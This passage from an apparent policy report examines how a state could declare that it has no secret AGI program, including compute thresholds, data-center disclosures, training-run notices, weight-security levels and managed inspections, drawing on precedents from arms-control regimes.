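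The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The largest training runs probably exceeded ten times that number in 2025, and the act lets the European Commission change the threshold without a new law. A declaration could similarly put the promise in its main text and the threshold in a dated annex that can be updated separately.

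Updates to the annex could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest publicly known run. This would keep attention on programs that could compete with the leading companies. But under the table's assumptions, after three years a state could secretly train a model with more than 6 × 10^27 operations, about 12 times as many as the largest run at signing. Lowering the threshold as methods improve would avoid this, but would cover more and more routine projects.

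Setting the threshold too low does less harm in a declaration than in a law that regulates companies, because the declaration covers only work that the state directs. The main drawback is that the government has to declare some harmless programs. Drafters should therefore prefer a low number and make it easier to lower than to raise. For example, the state could review the threshold every year, lower it at once if necessary, and raise it only after six months' public notice. If officials missed a review, the existing number would stay in force.

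The declaration could also cover any state-directed general-purpose model that did as well as the best publicly available one on a published set of tests, however little compute it used. This criterion would apply only after the agency had trained the model, and it would depend on the agency to run the tests honestly. But it would prevent a government from claiming that an AGI program was too small to count because it used unusually little compute.

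## What the declaration discloses

The most useful disclosure a state can make to other governments is a list of the country's large AI data centers with the computing capacity of each, because rivals can compare it with satellite images. A stated purpose, a contact point and the promise to forgo secret programs are much easier to disclose but provide far less information.

Governments have made similar disclosures for decades about nuclear research, chemical plants, biological laboratories, armies and missiles. The UN's disarmament chief, Nakamitsu (2026), said in *Annual meeting of subscribing States to the Hague Code of Conduct* that a UN advisory board was looking for new transparency measures, including some for emerging technologies.

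### Five earlier schemes

The Additional Protocol is an extra agreement that a state can sign with the IAEA. The agency's board approved the model text in 1997, after inspectors missed Iraq's secret work at Tuwaitha. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that a state must disclose its fuel-cycle research, every stage of the fuel cycle from uranium mines to waste, and the manufacture and export of nuclear equipment. Inspectors can visit declared locations at short notice.

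By the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons (73 percent) had an Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. But the five recognized nuclear powers and India have their own versions, which differ significantly from the model protocol, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021). The American version lets the government exclude activities of direct national security significance. The states most likely to build AGI are more like the nuclear powers than the 137 states, so they would probably want similar exceptions.

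The Chemical Weapons Convention requires annual reports on chemical plants. For the least tightly controlled chemicals on its lists, a state must declare any plant that makes more than 30 metric tons a year, and inspectors can visit plants that make more than 200. In *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), the OPCW, which implements the treaty, lists 101 states that reported on their activities in 2024. Only 76 met the deadline, and Kuwait filed a year late. Lateness is so common that a rival could not treat a missing report as a sign of cheating.

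The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so its members exchange annual forms on subjects such as laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programs. *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) counts 113 forms in 2024, from about 60 percent of the members. It reports broad agreement that the forms contain too little detail to show whether a state is obeying the treaty. The Soviet Union filed forms in the late 1980s while its Biopreparat program was still developing weapons. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, adds that few people analyze the forms and that access to many of them is restricted.

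Any threshold in an AI declaration would tempt states to report a figure just below it, as the Vienna Document's thresholds do for military exercises. Under that agreement, all 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe exchange military data every year, announce large exercises and accept inspections, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). A state must give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops and invite observers if at least 13,000 take part. In 2017 Russia and Belarus reported about 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, just under the threshold for inviting observers, while some Western governments thought the true number was several times higher.

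The Hague Code of Conduct asks states to describe their missile policies every year and announce launches in advance. It has 145 subscribers, but China, Pakistan and Iran have been reluctant to join. The share of subscribers submitting annual declarations rose from about a third in 2005 to more than two-thirds a few years later, and *The HCoC at Twenty* (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022) attributes the increase partly to a simplified form for states with nothing to report. A similar form for AI would let rivals tell a state with no large data centers from one that had not answered.

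### What each item reveals and costs

| Item | What a rival learns | What it costs the declaring state |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | The state's official position | The freedom to start a secret program without breaking its word |
| List of sites | Which large data centers the state acknowledges | Help for spies and saboteurs |
| Power and computing capacity | How large a model each site could train | Exposure of weak chips or illegal suppliers |
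| Owner and operator | Which companies work with the state | Possible foreign sanctions on those companies |
| Stated purpose | Little, unless later evidence contradicts it | Embarrassment if the purpose changes |
| Planned expansions | How much new construction to expect | Early warning to commercial competitors |
| Notice of very large training runs | When a stronger model may appear | A timetable for theft or sabotage |
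| Responsible official | Who answers for a false list | One more person with access to every relevant secret |
| Contact point | Whom to ask | A small staff and pressure to reply |
| Duration and withdrawal | How much warning to expect | A delay before the state can change course |

### The promise

A drafter should specify whether the promise is legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France had bound itself by publicly announcing that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests, even though it had signed no treaty requiring this. A government that wants to make only a political commitment should therefore say so in the text, though rivals may then take the promise less seriously.

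In the Hague Code, states also agree that being open about a missile program does not justify having one (nonproliferation.eu, *Key documents about the HCoC*, 2021). A similar clause in an AI declaration would let a rival welcome the disclosure of an AGI program without appearing to approve of the program.

### Sites and computing capacity

The list should include every large AI data center in the country, whether or not it belongs to a program the state must declare. A government that wanted to hide a program would leave it off a list of programs, and its rivals would have no way to notice. But if the list claimed to cover every large site, a rival that found an unlisted 200-megawatt data center would know the list was false without having to learn what the building was for.

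The declaration would reveal fairly little new information about the United States, since its companies already announce most of their large sites. China would reveal more. Either government would need to decide how precisely to give locations, because exact addresses help attackers.

The size at which a site must be listed determines how easily a state could evade the list. On H100 chips, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days needs about 200 megawatts for computing. If the list started at 100 megawatts, a state could do the run at two or three unlisted sites. If it started at 20 megawatts, the state would need at least ten, but the government would also have to list many more harmless buildings. Neighboring buildings with the same owner or operator should count as one site. Otherwise, a company could divide a campus into units below the limit.

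The state should also publish a national total that includes the small sites, so that rivals can judge how much attention those sites deserve. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires governments to report national totals for certain chemicals as well as details for each plant. If a state reported capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s and its listed sites accounted for 1.2 million, the small sites would hold the other 300,000. Those could complete the same training run in about 48 days if the state managed to connect them.

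A declaration should give ranges for both a site's power and its computing capacity, because sites with the same power can differ greatly in computing capacity. Disclosing both may be especially damaging for China. If a Chinese site reported 200 megawatts and between 100,000 and 200,000 H100 equivalents, it would use only 1 to 2 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. Huawei's Horinger campus may use up to 3.7 kilowatts, so American officials might conclude that the reported site contained smuggled Nvidia chips. China might insist on wider ranges, or on giving computing capacity only as a national total.

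Annual lists would go out of date quickly. Under the chemical convention, states have 90 days after the end of a year to report on it, so the figures can be 15 months old before the next report is due. The power capacity of the largest AI data center has been doubling every ten months, and at that rate it would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in that time. If states reported twice a year, within a month of the end of each half-year, the figures would be at most seven months old, and capacity would have grown by a factor of about 1.6.

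### Owners, users and purpose

The owner of a data center may rent it to another company to operate, and an intelligence agency may be a customer of either company. The Additional Protocol deals with a similar problem by covering research that a state funds, authorizes or controls, or that someone else does on its behalf. An AI declaration could include the share of each site that state bodies have reserved. A government that preferred not to reveal how much an intelligence agency used could give one range for all its agencies together, such as 5 to 25 percent of the site.

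The stated purpose is the easiest item to lie about. It still has some value, because an official who calls a site a climate research center will find it hard to explain later why an army unit controls access to its models. The Hague Code states that countries should not use space-launch programs to conceal missile programs, since space launchers and missiles are so similar. A declaration could likewise promise that no agency will hide a covered program inside a civilian data center.

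### Planned expansions and large training runs

A list of expansions planned for the next two years would include most of those already under way. Rivals can already see much of this construction, so they would benefit mainly from learning in advance that a new site was part of a declared plan, which might stop them from treating it as the start of a crash program. Under the Additional Protocol, states declare their general nuclear plans for the next ten years, but AI companies often cannot predict their own needs for even five.

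Notice of a training run needs a firm deadline. In July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific and informed several countries beforehand. As nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) reports, the US State Department complained that the notice came only a few hours ahead and lacked detail. The United States and 40 other countries then asked for at least 24 hours' notice. China's ambassador replied that earlier voluntary notices did not oblige his country to give more. The Hague Code would not have settled the argument even if China had joined, because it sets no clear deadline and does not clearly define which launches it covers.

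A day's notice may be enough to stop a government from mistaking a missile test for an attack, but it would be of little use for an AI training run. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about 13 days, so a rival given one day's notice would have about two weeks to ask questions before the model was finished. With 60 days' notice, the rival would have more than ten weeks.

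The notice should give the site, the starting month, the approximate size of the run and the purpose of the model. It does not need to describe the training method. The government could send it privately to other governments, which would keep it from criminals but not from a rival's spies.

### Officials, contact points and withdrawal

A contact point is useful but easy to provide. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) records that 18 of the 19 Middle Eastern members of the biological convention had named one. Only 12 had sent that year's form by mid-September 2025.

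The contact point matters most when a state stops listing something it previously declared. OPCW (2024) reports that its staff contacted seven states that had declared chemical activities for 2022 but filed nothing for 2023. A rival could similarly ask why a large data center was dropped from the declaration, and the text should set a deadline for the reply.

The official who signs the list needs the authority to question every ministry and intelligence agency. Otherwise, the official could unknowingly sign a false list. Preparing the list might also help the government, because agencies would have to compare what they were doing. CBW Events notes that the biological forms have this effect on ministries that do not normally discuss the subject.

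Some earlier schemes are weak on withdrawal. The Hague Code has no rules on how long it lasts or how a state can leave. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that in March 2023 Russia confirmed it was no longer providing the annual data required by the Vienna Document, but reportedly claimed it was not renouncing its obligations. An AI declaration should therefore lapse automatically if a list is very late, so that a state cannot keep the political credit after it stops reporting.

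A notice period also needs careful wording. The nuclear nonproliferation treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it announced its withdrawal and claimed that it had to wait only the one remaining day. A declaration should state that the full period starts again whenever a state cancels its notice. Twelve months would give rivals time to react, but a government that suspected another state of cheating might find that unacceptably long.

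### Data that regulators already have

Some governments already collect part of this information from companies. Under the EU AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used or will use 10^25 operations. It must also keep records of the model's compute, training time and energy use, which the Commission can request. A separate EU rule requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing power to report their energy use every year. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, and the energy rule exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection.

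California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The largest must publish safety plans, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. These laws provide definitions and safety information, but neither requires a company to list its data centers or give notice of a training run.

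The closest precedent in the United States was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It required companies to report plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report the location and capacity of any computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, about the rated peak of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

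A government could copy these forms and thresholds immediately, but it would have more trouble using the data. Companies gave the data to regulators who must protect trade secrets, so a government would need the companies' consent or a new law to pass it to a rival state. It may also lack data that another authority holds. The European Commission has information about American models, and California receives incident reports that the federal government does not necessarily see. Company reports would cover only the commercial part of the declaration, so the government would have to collect information about its own classified work separately.

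### A sample declaration

The following text is an illustration, not a declaration that any state has made. Annex A would define the covered programs, and Annex B would set the size at which a training run requires notice.

> [State] has no secret AGI program and will not start one. Annex A defines the programs this promise covers. Every January and July, [State] will publish its national total and a list of all sites with over 20 megawatts of power for AI computing that are on its territory or that its agencies use abroad. Neighboring buildings with a common owner or operator count as one site. For each site, the list will give the location, owner, operator, power and computing capacity in ranges, purpose, share reserved for state bodies, and expansions planned for the next two years. The [minister] will sign each list, and a contact point will answer other governments' questions within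 14 days. [State] will notify other governments 60 days before a covered program begins a training run larger than the amount in Annex B. Declaring a program does not oblige other states to approve of it. This declaration lasts five years, but it lapses if a list is over 60 days late. [State] may withdraw after 12 months' public notice. If it cancels the notice, the 12 months start again with any new notice.

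A government could evade clause 1 through the word "secret". It could describe an AGI program to a closed committee of its legislature, or to one ally, and then claim that the program was no longer secret. The drafter could prevent this by adding a sentence:

> A program is secret unless [State] has published its existence, sites, approximate size and purpose.

The problem in clause 4 is the word "begins". Suppose Annex B sets the limit at 5 × 10^26 operations. An agency could begin a run of 4 × 10^26 without giving notice, then continue training the same model in a second run of the same size. The model would have used 8 × 10^26 operations, but neither run would have exceeded the limit. A better version would count the training of the model as a whole:

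> [State] will notify other governments 60 days before the total training of any model in a covered program passes the amount in Annex B. The total includes training done for earlier versions.

The repaired clause still depends on the state's honest estimate of when the model will pass the limit. It should require the state to give notice immediately if training goes faster than planned, and to explain why the estimate was wrong.

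### A promise, data or visits

How much each form of declaration would reassure a rival depends on how much harder it is for a cheating state to provide than for an honest one. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state is hiding an AGI program. Let *h* be the chance that an honest state would make the offer and pass any checks, and *c* the chance that a cheating state would. After the state passes, the rival should put the chance of a hidden program at:

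*0.2c / (0.2c + 0.8h)*

The values of *h* and *c* below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| What the state offers | Honest state passes (*h*) | Cheating state passes (*c*) | Remaining chance of a hidden program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare promise | 90% | 80% | 18% |
| Promise with data | 80% | 40% | 11% |
| Promise with data and visits | 70% | 15% | 5% |

A promise without data barely changes a rival's estimate of the chance that the state has a hidden program. Declaring data, including a list of data centers, helps more because satellites might reveal a site left off the list. But if a cheating state hid its program inside a listed data center, it might have a 75 percent chance of passing a check of the data. The rival would then still put the chance of a hidden program at 19 percent, slightly higher than after a promise alone.

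Visits could reduce this problem if they were more than an occasional courtesy and the visitors learned who was using the computers. The only four visits that Maitre and Meyzonnade list from the Hague Code's first 20 years were to countries unlikely to arouse suspicion: one each to sites in Norway and Japan, and two to France's space center in French Guiana.

A state can also stop visits when other governments most need them. Russia suspended visits to check its Vienna Document data in early January 2022, according to the Bulletin, and invaded Ukraine the following month. The suspension gave Russia's neighbors a warning they would not have had if Russia had never agreed to visits.

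## Protecting model weights in a declared program

Declaring a program appears to conflict with securing its model weights, because a declaration lets other states see a program that weight security is meant to keep them away from. Site visits would reassure a rival more than any list, but they would also bring the rival's experts into the buildings where the weights are.

Declaring a program conflicts less with protecting its model weights than it may appear to, because most of the facts that reassure a rival are not the ones a thief needs. A data center's address and power draw help a rival check whether the state has kept its promise, but they are of little use to someone trying to break in over the internet. A diagram of the center's network would be very useful to a thief and would not help the rival with that check.

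### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The study, which drew on interviews with more than 30 experts, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to armed break-ins. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

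| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try every system they can find | Multifactor login; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of security |
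| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; no devices near the weights; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

The levels are based on expert judgment, and the experts disagreed most about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A government that feared losing a race to AGI would presumably make stealing the weights a top priority, so a declared AGI program needs something close to SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

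### How secure the laboratories are in 2026

Companies do not publish their security levels, according to *Security*, a talk posted by the research organization FAR.AI. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading companies at about SL3, which should stop criminals but not a determined state. It also reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, but a more capable attacker might get in through the same contractor.

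Few companies had planned for much stronger security. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes Anthropic as the only company whose safety policy, in an earlier version, aimed to protect model weights from states. Google DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, has produced the most detailed public work on the highest security level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force wants companies to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

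Under the draft, a company would keep its most sensitive weights in an enclave, a group of computers in one guarded building that are not connected to outside networks. The computers would run only approved code, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave. According to RAND, the weights of frontier models take up terabytes. If the limit were 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who had defeated every other defense would still need about 230 days to extract a two-terabyte model. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others expected them to fail and to disrupt normal work.

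Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether any long-distance link between sites can withstand attack by a capable state. They also want some protections that today's AI chips lack and that chipmakers need years to add.

The US government has begun to work on the problem. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance, parts of which may be classified, on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by other states, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025). In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to quickly develop cybersecurity standards for advanced AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A bill in the US Congress also called for a description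 of a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government facility. Writing such a description would be sensible planning, but a rival that learned of a classified version might mistake it for the plan of a secret AGI program.

If the leading laboratories' security is at SL3, as estimated, the most capable states could probably already steal their weights, and leaving the sites off a public list would not prevent that.

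### Security measures that hide a program

Most technical measures for protecting model weights do not affect how visible a program is. Encryption, two-person approval and frequent security tests can protect weights inside a building that every government knows about.

One of the strictest measures for protecting weights could make a program easier to detect. The draft SL5 standard requires companies to keep each enclave in one building and carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might rule out training a model across distant sites. A state that wanted to hide a large training run by splitting it among ten small data centers might therefore have to accept weaker protection for its weights.

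The draft also calls for windowless rooms, shielding against radio emissions, and power equipment that prevents spies from using electricity use to work out what the computers are doing. Satellite images would still show the building and its cooling equipment, so rivals would lose little information about its size. But a sealed and guarded site that wasn't on any list could raise the same suspicions as Beijing Military City.

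Strict rules for staff do more to reduce visibility. Under the draft, employees with sensitive jobs would have to report foreign contacts, and those closest to the weights would face intensive monitoring and restrictions after they left. These rules would make it harder for a rival to recruit a thief, but also harder for an engineer to reveal a secret program. Insiders were the best source of evidence about earlier secret projects. A government could preserve some of this evidence by letting staff report a false declaration to a court or legislature without breaking their secrecy agreements.

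Publishing less does not directly protect weights, since a paper about a training method doesn't contain them. Governments will probably want to protect the methods too. A later RAND report warns that methods are far harder to contain than weights, because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A state that stops its researchers from publishing for this reason should announce the policy. Otherwise, a rival might take the silence as a sign of a secret program, as Flyorov did in 1942.

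### The June 2026 suspension

Restricting foreigners' access can also make a program less visible, and the US government has imposed such a restriction suddenly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company received an order on June 12, 2026 to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Mythos 5 was a version of the same model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards and fewer users. Anthropic switched both off for all customers to make sure it complied.

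A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

Officials do not seem to have been worried about stolen weights. Anthropic believed someone had shown the government a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse, and considered the problem minor. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic said it would let federal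 authorities test future models before release.

During the suspension, other governments still knew that the models existed, who had built them and roughly what they could do, but they could no longer try them. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and the order, read literally, would have barred the institute's British staff from testing it further.

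An order like this does little to protect weights, because people who send questions to a model never receive its weights. It might slow distillation, but probably not by much. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models through millions of requests. They often used intermediaries to get around geographic restrictions, and might have evaded a nationality rule in the same way. A state program with no outside customers would be much harder to distill from, though it would also look more secretive.

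The order raises a legal problem for any declaration that promises visits by foreign inspectors. It applied to "deemed exports", in which a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the notice lifting the controls, which explicitly mentions deemed exports. A foreign inspector who learned something technical at an American data center might count as receiving one. The government should therefore decide in advance what inspectors may see and license it. Otherwise, a later export order could stop the visits while the declaration was still in force.

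### What each disclosure gives away

The promise itself, its duration, the withdrawal terms and the contact point do not help thieves or attackers. The stated purpose helps them little unless it is very specific.

A site's address is most useful to someone planning a physical attack. It is less useful to a spy who wants to recruit cleaners or pick up electronic emissions from nearby, and not much use to someone attacking over the internet.

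Figures for power and computing capacity show an attacker which sites matter most, but not how to get into them. The figures should be fairly coarse, because a monthly average is enough to show how large a site is, while very frequent readings could help a spy work out what the chips are doing. Other governments do not need a plan of the substations, generators and cooling pipes, which would show a saboteur how to shut the site down.

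Disclosing the general type of chip is fairly safe. Software versions, suppliers and delivery dates are more dangerous to disclose, because a spy agency could use them to tamper with equipment on its way to the site. The state can name the owner and operator, which spies usually know already, but it should leave out smaller contractors.

Disclosing expansion plans is risky because buildings are easiest to bug during construction. In 1985 the United States stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow after finding listening devices in the structure. A declaration can give the planned capacity and opening year without naming the builders or including floor plans.

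Notice of a large training run is the hardest item to declare safely. If it gives the site, starting month and size of the run, a thief can work out where a valuable new model will be and roughly when it will be ready. The state could instead name several possible sites and tell only inspectors which is the right one, but other governments would then find it harder to check the notice against satellite images.

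The office that prepares the declaration also needs protection, because its files would show which agencies use which sites. It should not hold passwords, network diagrams or technical details of the models, since it does not need them.

### Managed access

Weapons inspectors have long had to visit sites that contain secrets. Under an arrangement called managed access, the host lets them in but limits what they can see.

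The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state protect secrets during a challenge inspection, which another state can request if it suspects a breach of the treaty. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to choose a sample of rooms at random instead of visiting them all. If it refuses to show them something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove in another way that it is obeying the treaty. No state appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection, so these rules are largely untested outside practice exercises.

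Nuclear inspectors have more experience with protecting secrets during inspections. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for managed access, for example to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still check for undeclared nuclear work.

The most useful precedent for inspecting a data center is the inspection of centrifuge plants, which also contain long rows of similar machines with a secret design. Under an arrangement that several countries worked out with the IAEA by 1983, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at about two hours' notice and follow an agreed route. They can look for changes in the pipes between machines that would help the plant make weapons-grade uranium, without learning how the machines work.

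Suppose a state has declared a data center with 1,000 racks of AI chips. Inspectors would leave their phones and laptops at the gate, since, according to RAND, a $180 cable can provide full remote control of a device. Escorts would take them through the halls with the screens off and the network equipment covered. The inspectors would pick 60 racks at random, and technicians would open them so the inspectors could count the chips and check their type. If 50 of the 1,000 racks did not match the declaration, the inspectors would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. They could also compare the site's monthly electricity use with the declared range.

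Even the draft SL5 standard allows visitors into the most sensitive areas if someone with the highest clearance escorts them and the company logs what they do. Thiergart and colleagues mention vendors as visitors, but a rival's officials are much more worrying. A host might want to shut down a hall and lock away its weights before foreign inspectors entered. At $2 per chip-hour, closing a hall of 100,000 chips for a day would waste about $4.8 million, which a host could afford a few times a year but not every week.

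Counting chips does not show what they have computed. The draft calls for chips that can prove cryptographically which firmware they are running, and inspectors might eventually use similar proofs to learn about a chip's computations without seeing the weights. But the inspectors would need to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Chinese inspectors would have little reason to trust Nvidia.

### A list of targets

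Hendrycks and colleagues expect that rivals might attack data centers to stop an AGI program, and RAND includes military takeover among the ways to steal weights. An official list of a country's most important data centers would save an attacker a lot of intelligence work and show which sites to hit first. If the list were complete, the attacker would also know that the country had no large reserve sites elsewhere.

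Publishing the share of each site that state bodies have reserved could increase the risk of an attack on those sites. Under the laws of war, an attacker may strike a civilian building if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A government that declared a quarter of a commercial data center to be reserved for its army would make it easier for an attacker to argue that the center meets this test. This is a good reason to publish a single national figure for all state bodies and give the figures for individual sites only to inspectors.

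Declaring the location of a gigawatt campus in Indiana would probably give a hostile state little new information. Outsiders such as Epoch AI have already mapped the large sites, and a state capable of bombing a data center in the United States or China would also have its own satellites and spies. A declaration could reveal more about a 30-megawatt site that satellites might miss, or about state-run sites in China that outsiders know less about. It could also be more useful to terrorists, who have no satellites.

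A government can deal with much of the remaining danger by telling other states more than it tells the public. India and Pakistan do this with their nuclear facilities, although they have fought each other several times. Under an agreement they signed in 1988, each promises not to attack the other's nuclear facilities, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged unpublished lists that include the coordinates. A government declaring its AI program could publish only the town nearest each site and give exact locations privately to governments that promised not to attack the sites. A government might break this promise in a war, but it could probably have found most of the large sites anyway.

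The table divides the information accordingly, for a declaration that allows visits.

| Subject | Declare | Show only to inspectors | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Nearest town; exact coordinates privately to other governments | Halls on the agreed route | Guard posts, alarms and the rooms that hold weights |
| Power | A range for each site | Monthly meter readings | Frequent readings; plans of power lines, generators and cooling |
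| Chips | Computing capacity in ranges; national total | Number and type in randomly chosen racks | Software versions, suppliers and delivery dates |
| Owners and users | Owner, operator and the state's overall share | The state's share of each site | Staff names and smaller contractors |
| Training runs | Starting month, approximate size and purpose | The site | Weights, code and training methods |
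| Expansions | Planned capacity and opening year | New halls once they are ready | Builders and floor plans |
| Security | The rules for visitors | How escorts and logs work | Network design, test results and known weaknesses |

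## How rival states read a crash program or a promise not to start one

Rival governments are likely to fear a crash program even if it is public, and to give little weight to a bare promise not to start one. Officials in Beijing or Washington would judge such a promise alongside everything else the other side was doing, including chip controls, military contracts and speeches about winning. Promises have reassured rivals mainly when the rivals could see some of the results for themselves.

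### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) described the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. A government might likewise start a secret AGI program only to avoid being surprised by a rival. If the rival found out, it could not know that the motive was defensive, and might start a program of its own.

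Officials can make the problem worse by overlooking the option of mutual restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered the cases where only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did, but omitted the case where neither did, which made building look like the obvious choice. In his public case for an AGI program, Kuiken similarly compares an American AGI with a Chinese one and does not discuss a world in which neither government races.

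States can trust each other more easily if they can survive being cheated. Jervis's example is the American argument over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States would still be safe if the Soviet Union built one first, while supporters thought that would almost certainly be catastrophic. People who disagree about an AGI race often differ in the same way. A government can accept a promise that may be false if it expects to catch up within a year, but not if it expects whoever builds AGI first to gain a decisive advantage.

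*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* also argues that the dilemma is milder when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. The two are hard to tell apart in AI, because a model that finds software flaws can help its owner either fix them or exploit them.

### Costly signals

Rival states learn little from a promise that a dishonest government would make as readily as an honest one. Political scientists therefore look for costly signals, which a dishonest government would be less willing to send. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, or sink costs by spending money at the start, for example on moving troops.

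CSET, the Georgetown University center that studied Chinese military contracts, applies the idea to AI in its *Summary of Decoding Intentions*. The summary observes that "talk is cheap" and adds two kinds of signal to Fearon's. The examples in the table show how each kind could work in a declaration.

| Signal | When the state pays | Possible example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public promise by the head of state | The secret program may be worth the embarrassment |
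| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | Building secure rooms for foreign inspectors | A cheating state may pay too |
| Installment costs | Later and repeatedly, whatever it does | Keeping accounts of chips in data centers | A cheating state may pay too |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it recovers the money if it keeps its word | Leaving valuable chips in another country, which can seize them | The chips may be worth less than the secret program |

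Tying hands works only if the state is likely to be caught. Suppose a secret program would be worth *G* to a government if it stayed hidden, that exposure would end the program and cost the government *C*, and that the chance of exposure is *p*. On average, cheating is worth:

*(1 − p)G − pC*

The record of earlier secret projects suggested a roughly 30 percent chance that outsiders would discover a project within three years. With *p* at 30 percent, *C* would have to be more than 2.3 times *G* to make cheating not worth the risk. If the government thinks AGI would transform its position in the world, no ordinary scandal would do that much damage. If regular inspections raised *p* to 80 percent, *C* would need to be only a quarter of *G*. A public promise is therefore much more credible when there is also a good way to check it.

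Spending money to look sincere may not help. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a peaceful one does, because trust gives it time to finish its weapon. Suppose trust is worth 10 points to a peaceful state and 30 to an aggressive one. The peaceful state would never spend more than 10 to win that trust, and the aggressive state would gladly spend the same, so the rival could not tell from the spending which kind of state it faced.

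*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains that a credible signal must be hard for a dishonest state to send but can be easy for an honest one. If inspectors can choose which racks of chips to open, an honest government might lose a few hours of computing, while a government with something to hide could lose its whole program.

### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Yoder argues that states have a harder time showing they are peaceful than showing they are willing to fight, for three reasons that all apply to AGI.

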